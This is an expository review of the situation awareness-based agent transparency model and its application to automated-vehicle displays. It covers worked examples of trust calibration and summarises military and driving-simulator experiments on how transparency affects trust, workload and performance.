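# Situation awareness-based agent transparency in automated vehicle displays

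## The three-level model and what it asks a car to show

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model is a framework for deciding what an automated system should show the person who works with it. It sorts the information into three levels: what the system is doing and intends to do, why it does that, and what it expects to happen as a result. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida published the model in 2014 with soldiers who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles in mind. Researchers on automated driving have since adopted it because a person in a car that steers itself has much the same problem as those soldiers and must judge from the outside whether to intervene.

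The importance of that judgement depends on the car's level of automation. The industry usually uses a scale from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises and must step in when something goes wrong, whether or not the car gives a warning. At SAE Level 3, the driver may look away but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. At SAE Level 4, the car needs no driver within its set conditions, so its display informs or reassures a person who has no duty to act. Some papers use an older scale from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, whose highest level, Level 4, describes a car that needs nothing from its occupants in normal use.

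### From a person's awareness to a machine's display

In the model that the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988 and expanded in 1995, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A driver who sees brake lights ahead has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she understands that the traffic is stopping for a junction, and the third if she also foresees that the gap will close within a few seconds. Each level builds on the one below, because a driver cannot project the movement of a car she has not seen.

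*A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving* (Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour, 2020) describes assisted driving as two situation awareness processes that run side by side, one in the driver and one in the car's software. A driver in an ordinary car needs to know about the road, her own position and the state of the vehicle. Once software does part of the driving, she also needs a working understanding of the software. Drivers who lack this understanding tend to rely on the software too heavily, and Kridalukmana and colleagues name over-reliance as the primary factor in many fatal crashes with such systems.

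The SAT model lists what a display should supply to fill that gap. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of what a person knows about a situation. The SAT levels describe what an interface reveals about an agent, meaning a machine or program that pursues goals with some independence. They also drew on the "beliefs, desires, intentions" scheme for building software agents, and on the engineer John Lee's proposal that a system should display its purpose, process and performance simply enough not to overwhelm the operator.

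SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The design chapter of the same report adds progress, current performance and basic planning details, such as the routes the agent may take. SAT level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances the agent takes into account. An affordance is a feature of the surroundings that makes an action possible or easier, such as a clear line of sight. Level 2 also includes resource limits, risks and trade-offs between alternatives. SAT level 3 covers the agent's projection of the future, which consists of predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the agent's known limitations. The levels have overlapped from the start, since Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both SAT level 2 and SAT level 3.

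Uncertainty enters the model at SAT level 3, as a property of the projections. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) points out that this goes beyond Endsley's original conception. In practice, designers have also shown uncertainty about level 1 content. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from one of the Army's test cases, the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for infantry. In one version of its display, the designers added uncertainty as an extra layer on top of the three levels and drew it as auras around the level 1 icons, which stood for things the robot had perceived in its environment. A car's software can have both kinds of uncertainty, about whether the shape ahead is a cyclist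 and about what a clearly recognised cyclist will do.

Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, whereas the SAT levels are separate, so a display may leave one out. For example, Chen and colleagues note that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (SAT level 1) and the projected outcome (SAT level 3). Leaving information out is meant to limit workload, the mental effort that a task demands. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with every added item because the operator has more to read, although a projection can offset part of that increase by sparing the operator a mental calculation.

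The 2018 revision, which followed three programmes of experiments with military agents, keeps the three levels and adds communication from the human to the machine. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that a machine able to learn from people, or at least to interpret their input, also needs information about the human's goals, reasons and expectations. They call this bidirectional transparency. For example, a planning agent might report that its plan satisfies constraints x, y and z. An operator who knows from a new intelligence report that z no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it, but only because the agent disclosed z.

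The revised version, the Dynamic SAT model, also links the three kinds of content in loops. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree determines which obstacles matter and which arrival the vehicle can predict. On the way to the sign, it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because the outcome doesn't match its prediction, it needs a new goal, getting out of the mud, which leads to new reasons and projections.

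Cars already have a rough version of the return channel. Kridalukmana and colleagues mention that the assistance system can monitor the driver through gaze tracking and sensors that detect hands on the wheel. Driving experiments can use the model without a return channel. *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance* (2024), a simulator experiment on SAE Level 4 driving from Tongji University in Shanghai, based its displays on the three original levels, and participants could respond to them only by taking over or letting the car drive.

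### A cyclist and a parked van

An invented example illustrates the levels. A car is driving itself along a town street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. A cyclist is 60 metres ahead, riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second, and a van is parked at the kerb 15 metres in front of the cyclist. The cyclist will reach the van in three seconds and will have to move out into the car's lane to pass it. Another car is coming the other way. The automated car begins to brake.

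A display at SAT level 1 gives the action and the intention: "Slowing to 18 km/h, staying in lane". SAT level 2 adds the reason, a van blocking the cyclist's way, and the constraint, oncoming traffic that leaves no room to overtake. SAT level 3 adds predictions that the cyclist will pull out in about three seconds and that the car will settle in behind him at his speed, then overtake once the road is clear. It should also show how certain the predictions are, perhaps by drawing the cyclist's likely course as a shaded band instead of a single line. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges and graphics because people find numerical probabilities confusing.

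SAT level 1 by itself tells this driver little, since she can already feel the car slowing, but the reason for slowing is harder to guess. If the display said "Slowing for parked van" and did not mention the cyclist, she could suspect before he moved that the car had not detected him. A projection can show her that the car has detected the cyclist but wrongly predicts that he will stop behind the van. Each added level therefore gives the driver another chance to catch an error, provided that she reads it.

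During a two-second glance at a screen, a car holding 50 km/h covers 27.8 metres, nearly half of the original distance to the cyclist. Even if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 23.8 metres. The glance also takes up two of the three seconds before the cyclist pulls out.

### Where the planned path belongs

If the display also showed a green line on the road marking the car's planned path, that line would be SAT level 1 by the Army's reports. Chen and colleagues place intentions and proposed actions at this level. One of their examples is a map on which a dashed line shows an unmanned vehicle's potential path and turns solid once the operator has confirmed the plan. Cha and colleagues illustrate the same level with the planned paths of drones. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*,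 summarize the level as the agent's "current actions and plans".

Driving researchers often read the levels differently. They follow Endsley, whose first level is perception, and take level 1 to be the objects the car has detected. They count the planned path as projection, or level 3, because it lies in the future. A green line showing the planned path can therefore be level 1 in one paper and level 3 in another.

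Both readings have some support in the Army's work. The squad robot's SAT level 1 display included its location, its current goal and its perception of the environment, so detected objects fit at that level. For a system that manages several unmanned vehicles, Chen and colleagues propose wide margins around projected paths to indicate uncertainty about execution, and they list those margins under SAT level 3. A crisp green line would then be SAT level 1, and blurring its edge would add some SAT level 3 content.

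The confusion probably arises because the driver has to be aware of both the road and the car. A soldier whose robot is out of sight learns about the robot's surroundings from the robot, but a driver can see the road through the windscreen. A box drawn around a cyclist mainly shows her that the car has detected him, since she can usually see him herself. The box counts as perception of the road under Endsley's levels, but as information about the agent's state under the SAT model.

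An automated car's software usually works in stages, which offer another way to sort the same material. Detection turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed. Some designers of visual displays start from these stages. Matching the stages to the three levels in order makes detection level 1, prediction level 2 and planning level 3, but the Army's definitions give a different result.

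| Item on the display | Place in the SAT model, by the Army's definitions | Stage of the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cyclist | SAT level 1 (perceived environment) | Detection |
| "Slowing to 18 km/h" | SAT level 1 | Planning |
| Green line for the car's own path | SAT level 1 | Planning |
| "Van blocks the cyclist's way" | SAT level 2 | None of its own |
| Arrow for the cyclist's expected move | SAT level 3 | Prediction |
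| Wide margin around the car's path | SAT level 3 | Prediction and planning |

No stage of the software outputs a reason (the fourth row). A typical planner scores many candidate paths and picks the best one, and the cyclist, the van and the oncoming car all contribute to the score. To put "because of the cyclist" on a screen, a designer has to extract that reason, for instance by checking whether the plan would change without the cyclist. A drawing of detections, predictions and paths can therefore show the processing completely and still leave the driver to infer the reason, which belongs to SAT level 2.

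The green line is wrong as a statement of intention only if the car is planning something else, but it is wrong as a projection if the car ends up somewhere else. If the cyclist brakes hard and the car revises its plan, the old line was correct about the car's intention but wrong about its path. Anyone comparing studies therefore needs to check what was on the screen before applying a "level 3" result from one experiment to another. The Tongji experiment stays close to the Army's usage. Its SAT level 1 display shows the car's current action, and SAT level 3 adds a projection of how the event will unfold.

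### Trust calibration

Designers hope this information will help people trust the car as much as it deserves. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of leaving the system in control. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's ability.

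Higher trust therefore does not prove that trust is better calibrated. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower it. In their matrix of possible outcomes, trust is calibrated when the operator accepts a correct decision or corrects a wrong one. Overriding a correct decision shows distrust, which leads to disuse, while accepting a wrong one shows overtrust, which leads to misuse. A separate row covers the operator who overrides a wrong decision but then makes a wrong adjustment. Similarly, a driver can be right to take the wheel and still steer badly.

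A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Drivers meet 100 events in a simulator, and the car handles 90 correctly and fails in 10. With display A, drivers intervene in 5 of the 90 events the car handles correctly and 2 of the 10 failures. With display B, they intervene in 9 and 8, respectively.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Good events, driver leaves the car in control | 85 | 81 |
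| Good events, driver intervenes needlessly | 5 | 9 |
| Failures, driver intervenes | 2 | 8 |
| Failures, driver leaves the car in control | 8 | 2 |
| All events left to the car (reliance) | 93 | 83 |
| All correct decisions | 87 | 89 |

Drivers rely on the automation in 93 events with display A and 83 with display B. With display B, they make slightly more correct decisions, 89 against 87, and catch four times as many failures. They also intervene needlessly four more times, but each needless intervention might waste a few seconds, while any of the failures missed with display A could have ended in a collision.

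The total of correct decisions is a weak guide here, because good events dominate it. If failures were rarer, say 10 in 10,000 events, and drivers intervened at the same rates, display A would lead to more correct decisions than display B, about 9,437 against 8,999, although its drivers would still miss 8 of the 10 failures. It is better to report the two rates separately, or to combine them in a measure that does not depend on how common failures are. Chen and colleagues describe their matrix in the terms of signal detection theory, whose sensitivity index, d′, is such a measure. It expresses how well people tell one kind of event from another, and is calculated as the standard normal score of the intervention rate in failures minus that of the intervention rate in good events. Zero means that drivers intervene as readily when the car is right as when it is wrong. Display A scores 0.75 and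 display B scores 2.12.

Suppose the experimenter had staged only the 90 good events. Drivers would have left the car in control in 94% of them with display A and 90% with display B. A paper could truthfully report that display A raised reliance, and perhaps trust ratings too, but nothing in the data would show that these drivers do not take over when the car fails. A study must include failures if it is to test calibration. Chen and colleagues' account suggests an alternative, varying the system's reliability to see whether trust is low when the system is unreliable and high when it is reliable, but that too requires a system that sometimes fails. The Tongji experiment counts every takeover that the car has not requested as a lack of reliance. Its simulated car could handle every situation on the road, so a takeover was never needed to correct a failure.

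### How experiments measure the effects

Most studies of transparency measure participants' trust in the system with a questionnaire of statements to rate, often a version of a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Boyce and colleagues used a modified version before and after the session, and also a scale Schaefer designed for trust in robots. A change between the two sittings is more informative than a single score, because people start with different opinions of machines. Neither shows whether trust is calibrated unless researchers can compare the ratings with the system's actual performance.

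The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index. After a drive, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the experimenter averages the ratings or compares them one by one. Because participants report their own workload after the drive, a brief peak of effort during a two-second glance may have little effect on the scores.

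Awareness is harder to measure. Self-rated tests, in which participants judge how well they understood the situation, are quick, but a driver who never noticed the cyclist has no reason to give herself a low score. Probe-based tests use questions with right and wrong answers. In the best-known form, Endsley's SAGAT, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the questions. In the street with the van, the experimenter might ask what is ahead on the right, why the car is slowing and what it will do next, one question for each of Endsley's levels. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report results from questions of this kind about the squad robot. The interruptions make a simulated drive less natural, and the experimenter can't freeze traffic on a real road.

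Takeover time usually runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. When the car fails without warning, there is no request, so timing has to start at the failure or when a driver could first have noticed it. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres in half a second. Takeover quality covers what happens next, such as the smallest time to collision, the hardest braking, the strongest sideways acceleration or any departure from the lane. A fast takeover can still be a poor one, for example if the driver grabs the wheel at once and swerves towards an oncoming car.

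Some experiments also infer trust from what people do between events. In the Tongji study, participants watched digits on the centre screen and pressed a key whenever a digit matched the one before it. The experimenters recorded participants' scores and the share of time they spent looking at the road, and took a good score and little time looking at the road as signs of trust in the car. That reading is reasonable at SAE Level 4, but at Level 2 the same behaviour would mean that the driver had stopped supervising.

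## What experiments outside driving found

Driving researchers took many of their expectations about the SAT model from Army experiments on two simulated systems, a robot that travels with an infantry squad and a software planner that directs unmanned vehicles. The planner experiments are the better test of trust calibration because people had to accept or reject advice that was sometimes wrong, whereas in the robot experiments they watched and answered questions.

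### Watching a squad robot

The robot was the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated mule that carries supplies. In their 2014–15 experiment, Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group's display (SAT level 1) was a map of the route with coloured icons showing the state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, perception and communications. The second group's map also had zones that explained changes in those resources (SAT level 2). Red zones marked shelling, radio jamming or rough ground, and green zones marked conditions that would help the robot. The third group's map had all of this plus icons showing the robot's prediction of the resources it would have left at the end, and fainter zones where its information was uncertain. After about 45 minutes of training, the students watched six scenarios and answered the same eight questions three times in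 each.

On the question of why a resource had fallen, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. But the first group's map had no zones, so those students could not have known the answer, and Boyce and colleagues left such questions out when they compared all three groups. The groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four remaining questions. A combined test found a difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but no follow-up comparison was significant. The second and third groups did not differ even when the analysis included questions about the zones. Awareness tests in cars have the same problem. A driver whose screen draws a box around each cyclist can report which cyclists the car has detected. That is useful knowledge, but a high score on the question shows little more than that she looked at the screen.

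The evidence for an effect on trust was weak. On a questionnaire with a maximum of 77 points, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second group and fell by one or two points in the others. The difference in these changes was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a second questionnaire, about trust in robots, showed no such pattern. The third group also scored almost seven points higher than the first before either had used its display. Workload averaged 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, differences that could easily be due to chance. Boyce and colleagues regard the experiment as a pilot because the groups were so small.

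At the end, the students named the parts of the display they had found useful. In the second group, 11 of the 15 named the zones. In the third group, whose map had the same zones, only 3 named them, while 12 named the icons for current status and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. It looks as though the extra material led people to fall back on the simplest part of the display. If so, adding SAT level 3 to a display can make SAT level 2 less useful.

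*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays to separate predictions from uncertainty. The first gave basic information about the robot and its actions, and the second added an icon for its reasons. The third added predictions, using one, two or three red blocks to show the robot's expected use of a resource. The fourth showed uncertainty by making some blocks half transparent. For example, one solid and one faint block meant that a small loss was certain and a moderate one was possible. Participants watched the robot pass obstacles while looking out for targets in the surroundings. At the obstacles, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked questions at each of Endsley's three levels.

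*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports the results level by level. Scores on perception did not differ between displays. The display with predictions produced the best scores on questions about the robot's reasons, reliably better than the display with reasons alone. It also produced the best scores on questions about what would happen next, reliably better than both simpler displays. Trust followed the same order, and workload did not differ. Oddly, adding reasons alone did not raise scores on the questions about reasons. Perhaps people worked out why the robot had acted once they saw what it was trying to avoid.

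The fourth display, which was the fullest and included uncertainty, did not differ reliably in awareness or trust from any of the other three, including the one with predictions. This makes the result weaker evidence than Bhaskara suggests for the view that too much information can hurt.

### Judging a planner's advice

The planner came from a US military project called IMPACT, in which one person and a software agent defend a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, simulated a simplified version. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan A was right in five out of eight missions. In the other three, Plan B was right because the participant had received information that the agent lacked, such as a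 change in what the commander wanted.

Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each display. The SAT level 1 display showed only the plan. The SAT level 2 display added text and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage had influenced the recommendation. The SAT level 3 display also used transparent wedges and vehicle icons to mark uncertain projections, and added sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

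Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the gain over the simplest one. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures, using the group averages for d′.

| SAT levels shown | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | All Plan A recommendations accepted | All correct choices | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% | 0.83 |
| 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 |
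| 1, 2 and 3 | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% | 2.10 |

People with the simplest display did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right 63% of the time. When the display also gave reasons, people accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. Adding the SAT level 3 information reliably improved only the rejection of bad plans, which rose by another 14 points. Neither decision time nor workload differed among the displays.

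Participants accepted about two thirds of the recommendations with every display, so overall reliance hardly changed, but they accepted more of the correct ones with the fuller displays. Calibration requires telling good plans from bad ones. The rejection rate for bad plans doesn't measure this by itself, because a person who distrusted the agent completely would reject every plan, good or bad.

Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment rated the agent's decisions as more trustworthy with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was right equally often with both. The ratings alone do not show whether trust moved closer to the level the agent's accuracy justified or further above it. The evidence that participants had become better at judging the advice comes from their choices. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, report that both misuse and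 disuse fell with the two fuller displays.

In an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, trust ratings did not match how well participants judged an agent's suggestions. Participants guided a convoy while the agent suggested changes of route. One display gave only the suggestion, and a second added a short reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog". A third also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, which participants were unsure how to interpret. With the short reason alone, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with either other display and did not reject more of the right ones. Yet this display received the lowest trust ratings, reliably lower than the third display's, although the overall pattern in the ratings was weak. Choosing the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have led to more overtrust.

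In a second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants more information about their surroundings, and the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency. A driver looking through a windscreen is probably more like these participants than those in the first experiment, at least when the reason for the car's action is visible.

### Adding uncertainty

Mercado and colleagues had introduced projections and uncertainty together. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, reports a follow-up experiment on the base-defence task that added them one at a time. All three displays included SAT levels 1 and 2. The second added the predicted success of each plan, and the third also stated what the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead, for example that a search of unknown length would be short.

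Participants made the most correct choices with the third display. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in rejecting bad plans, with a similar trend in accepting good ones. This would make sense if people use stated assumptions to work out where a plan might be wrong. For example, someone who reads that the agent's plan assumes a short search, but has just received a message suggesting a long one, has a specific reason to reject the plan.

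However, participants took longer to decide with the fullest display than with SAT levels 1 and 2 alone, although they did not report a higher workload. Ratings of trust did not improve significantly when the display included uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an unmanned-vehicle interface built on the SAT model, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although performance improved. People may therefore dislike the information that helps them most, so a car maker that relied on customer ratings might remove it.

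The Army team's summaries are more favourable than some of these results. In 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that task performance in the robot and planner experiments had "consistently" improved as the agents became more transparent. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) also states that participants calibrated their trust better. The planner experiments support both claims. The robot experiments only weakly support the claim about trust, because participants had no advice to accept or reject and nobody could observe whether they relied on the robot at the right times. Barnes and colleagues are more cautious about showing uncertainty and call its benefit unclear, especially for the robot.

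### Seventeen studies

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They searched for papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021, screened 1,575 and kept 17. Nine of the studies came from the military and two concerned automated cars. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model, while the rest drew on other ideas of what a transparent system should show. The reviewers found an overall benefit, but it depended on what participants had to do.

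| Participants' task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions; response times mixed | No change | One study, with conflicting measures |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower | Better or unchanged |
| Monitor only | 6 | Few measurements | Mixed | Mixed |

The evidence is thus clearest for people who must judge a proposal and weakest for people who only watch, as participants did in both studies of automated cars. A driver at SAE Level 2 supervises the system, but for long stretches of a drive this means watching it without having to make a decision. Participants in the planner experiments had to make a decision in every mission, so they never had to notice unprompted that something needed checking.

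Results also varied within the groups. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in three experiments. In two of them, most information about the automation appeared beside the plant components it concerned, and the operators responded faster and reported less workload. In the third, a single agent ran the whole plant and had separate displays. Awareness and workload did not change, and operators became worse at detecting deviations in the process. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The type of agent had also changed, so the placement of the information may not fully explain the result. Still, explaining a car's driving on a screen in the centre console might draw the driver's attention away from the road in the same way.

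In another of the studies, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less often when the planning software was more transparent. This could mean that they understood the proposals faster, or that a well-explained proposal seemed not to need checking. We would need to know how many bad diversions they accepted to tell which explanation is right.

The finding that transparency rarely adds workload should also be treated with caution. Only two of the 17 studies found an increase. In one, people supervised a robot in a maze, and the researchers attributed the increase to the amount of text on the display. In the other, an experiment with the squad robot, eye tracking showed longer fixations on the display as the designers added symbols. A different eye-tracking study found no such effect. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small experiment can easily miss a modest increase. Most of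 the studies used students or other people without experience of the job. The reviewers could not make a closer numerical comparison because statistical reporting was patchy, and they did not examine trust.

### Levels stacked on levels

All 17 studies used cumulative displays, in which each level added information to the one before, so the kind and amount of information changed together. When people did better with SAT levels 1, 2 and 3 than with levels 1 and 2, the level 3 projections might have helped, or the additional text might have helped by making them spend longer on the decision.

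With such a design, Mercado and colleagues' results cannot show how SAT level 3 would affect rejection rates without level 2. The rates were 55% with level 1, 67% with levels 1 and 2, and 81% with all three. If a fourth display had combined levels 1 and 3 and omitted the reasons given at level 2, the rate would have been 69% if level 3 added 14 points regardless of what else was on the screen. It would have stayed near 55% if people could not interpret the projections without the reasons, and it could have reached 81% if the reasons added nothing once the projections were there.

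An experiment could measure the effect of SAT level 3 with and without the reasons given at level 2 by comparing four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, levels 1 and 3, and all three. A fifth display, with as much text as the fullest one but nothing useful in the added part, would show how much the amount of text matters. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion of leaving out level 2 when time is short, and a later driving experiment tested it.

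Stacking also makes experiments hard to compare. Bhaskara points out that the step above "reasons" added uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' study, predicted outcomes in Selkowitz and colleagues' study, and the age of a report in the convoy experiment. The first two additions raised trust, but adding the report's age undid the benefit of showing the reason. Saying that "high transparency" helps or harms therefore means little without specifying what was on the screen.

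### Seconds instead of minutes

The planner's displays were written for someone at a desk. In Stowers and colleagues' interface, the reasons for a single plan could be 24 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, they take six seconds to read, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. In the street with the parked van, the cyclist would have pulled out when the driver was halfway through the text. Even the ten words of the convoy agent's recommendation and reason would take 2.5 seconds, or 35 metres.

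Participants in these experiments could decide slowly with little penalty, so a display could improve their accuracy by making them think for longer. Drivers do not always have time for that. In 2017 Bhaskara wrote that researchers still had to test transparency under conditions including time pressure and additional workload, either of which might weaken its effect.

The squad robot's designers used icons and blocks instead of sentences, and some of their participants had to look for targets while watching the display. Of the tasks in these experiments, this is the most similar to dividing attention between a screen and the road. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that transparency had little effect on how accurately people detected such targets. This is mildly reassuring, although missing a target in the simulation had no physical consequences.

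## Explanations of what the car does and why

A driver can listen to an explanation without taking her eyes off the road, but speech takes time and the car may have to act within a second. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages of two to seven words on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students steered and controlled the speed themselves. The car only braked automatically in emergencies, when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, which is far less automation than SAE Level 2.

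In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, three groups of students heard a message about a second before the car braked, and a fourth group heard none. The first group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. The second heard a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", and the third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The experiment predates the use of the SAT model in cars, but the "how" message corresponds to SAT level 1 and the "why" message roughly to level 2. None of the messages contained a projection.

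### Safer but less pleasant

Each student drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway, while the simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the road edge. The messages had a significant effect only on how often the car ran over the edge. Students who heard just "Car is braking" did so 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who were not told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference.

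Koo and colleagues conclude that announcing the action without the reason is dangerous, which is a strong conclusion to base on one measure out of six. Their test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.011, and a standard correction for six measures would require less than 0.008. They suggest that "Car is braking" led the student drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so the drivers neglected the steering too. But the researchers did not ask the drivers who they thought was in charge, and they do not report whether the cars left the road soon after a message or at other times.

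The students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The two groups that heard the reason gave it higher scores than the two that did not (24.3 against 21.4, p < 0.05). Koo and colleagues call this index "machine acceptance" and treat it as a measure of trust, although a driver could well call a car dominant because she distrusts it.

The students also rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. They felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard the full sentence. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's averages are inconsistent with its description of the scoring.

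Drivers who heard the most informative message therefore steered best but were in the worst mood. Koo and colleagues attribute the bad mood to overload, since a driver who hears both parts has to think about the car and the road at once. That is plausible, but they did not measure workload.

Word order may also have mattered. At 2.5 words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and ends before the car brakes. The full sentence takes 2.8 seconds. Drivers who heard it were first told about the braking, which they were about to feel anyway, and heard the word "obstacle" after two seconds, when the car had already been braking for one. "Obstacle ahead, braking" would have put the reason first and taken 1.2 seconds, but nobody tested it.

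It is also possible that the full sentence made drivers more alert, and that being alert on a road full of hazards is unpleasant. Similarly, in the planner experiments, showing uncertainty improved decisions but seemed to make the interface less usable.

Koo and colleagues recommend the full sentence for critical situations and suggest that the reason alone might be best in other situations. The second suggestion goes beyond their data, because every message in the experiment accompanied emergency braking.

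### When the reason does not reveal the action

Koo and colleagues had a separate group for every combination of the two messages, unlike the military studies, which used cumulative displays. A cumulative design would have compared only silence, "Car is braking" and the full sentence, and giving a reason would have seemed to improve steering. The results from the group that heard only the reason show that a reason improved steering only when the car also announced its action.

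If a car can only brake for an obstacle, reporting the obstacle also tells the driver what the car will do. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, studied a car that could either brake or change lanes when another vehicle merged in front of it. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 22 drivers supervised this SAE Level 2 car on a highway. Each driver tried five interfaces. One gave no information about the automation. The other four reported the merging vehicle, with or without the car's planned manoeuvre, either on a centre-console screen alone or on the screen and in speech.

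The spoken messages were "merging vehicle detected" and then "we are slowing down" or "we are changing lane". Adding the manoeuvre to the message raised trust significantly in the interfaces with speech, but made no significant difference with the screen alone. The car could respond to a merging vehicle in either way, so these drivers had more to gain from hearing the action than the students in Koo and colleagues' study did.

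The higher trust did not show in the drivers' behaviour. They could override the car by braking, and about the same number did so with each interface. Eight drivers braked at least once with each of the five interfaces, and eight never braked. The automation did not fail in any of the events, so the experiment did not test trust calibration.

A more recent experiment also found benefits from giving reasons, this time in text shown after the event. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) put 46 people in a simulated car that sometimes blocked their control inputs or took control. Text that gave the reason led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than text about who had control. But people's opinion of the intervention depended mainly on the driving situation, and the wording had only a minor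 influence.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) starts from Endsley's levels of awareness instead of the SAT model. The participants were 340 licensed US drivers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They watched six simulated drives, each 30 to 45 seconds long, in which an automated car behaved in a way that was hard to understand. In one, the car stops abruptly, and a pedestrian then crosses from behind a bus. In another, it stops well short of a green light and waits for an emergency vehicle to pass.

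In the pedestrian video, the perception group read "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension group also read "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street". The projection group read both lines and a third, "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian". Half of the groups only read the text, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice speak it. A control group received no explanation, making seven groups of about 49 people each.

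The levels were cumulative, as in the military displays, so the results don't show the effect of a projection on its own. The experiment does separate the effect of the content from that of its delivery, because people received the same words with and without the voice.

| Group | Trust | Workload | Satisfaction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | No different from control | No different from control | With text only, higher than in the projection group |
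| Comprehension | Highest | Highest; above control and perception | With text only, higher than in the projection group |
| Projection | No different from control | No different from control | Higher with the voice than without it |

After each video, participants rated their trust on a scale with items such as whether the car had made a safe judgement and whether they would have done better themselves. The comprehension group reported significantly higher trust than the other two explanation groups and the control group, but the differences were small. The level of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the scores. Adding the voice made no difference to trust.

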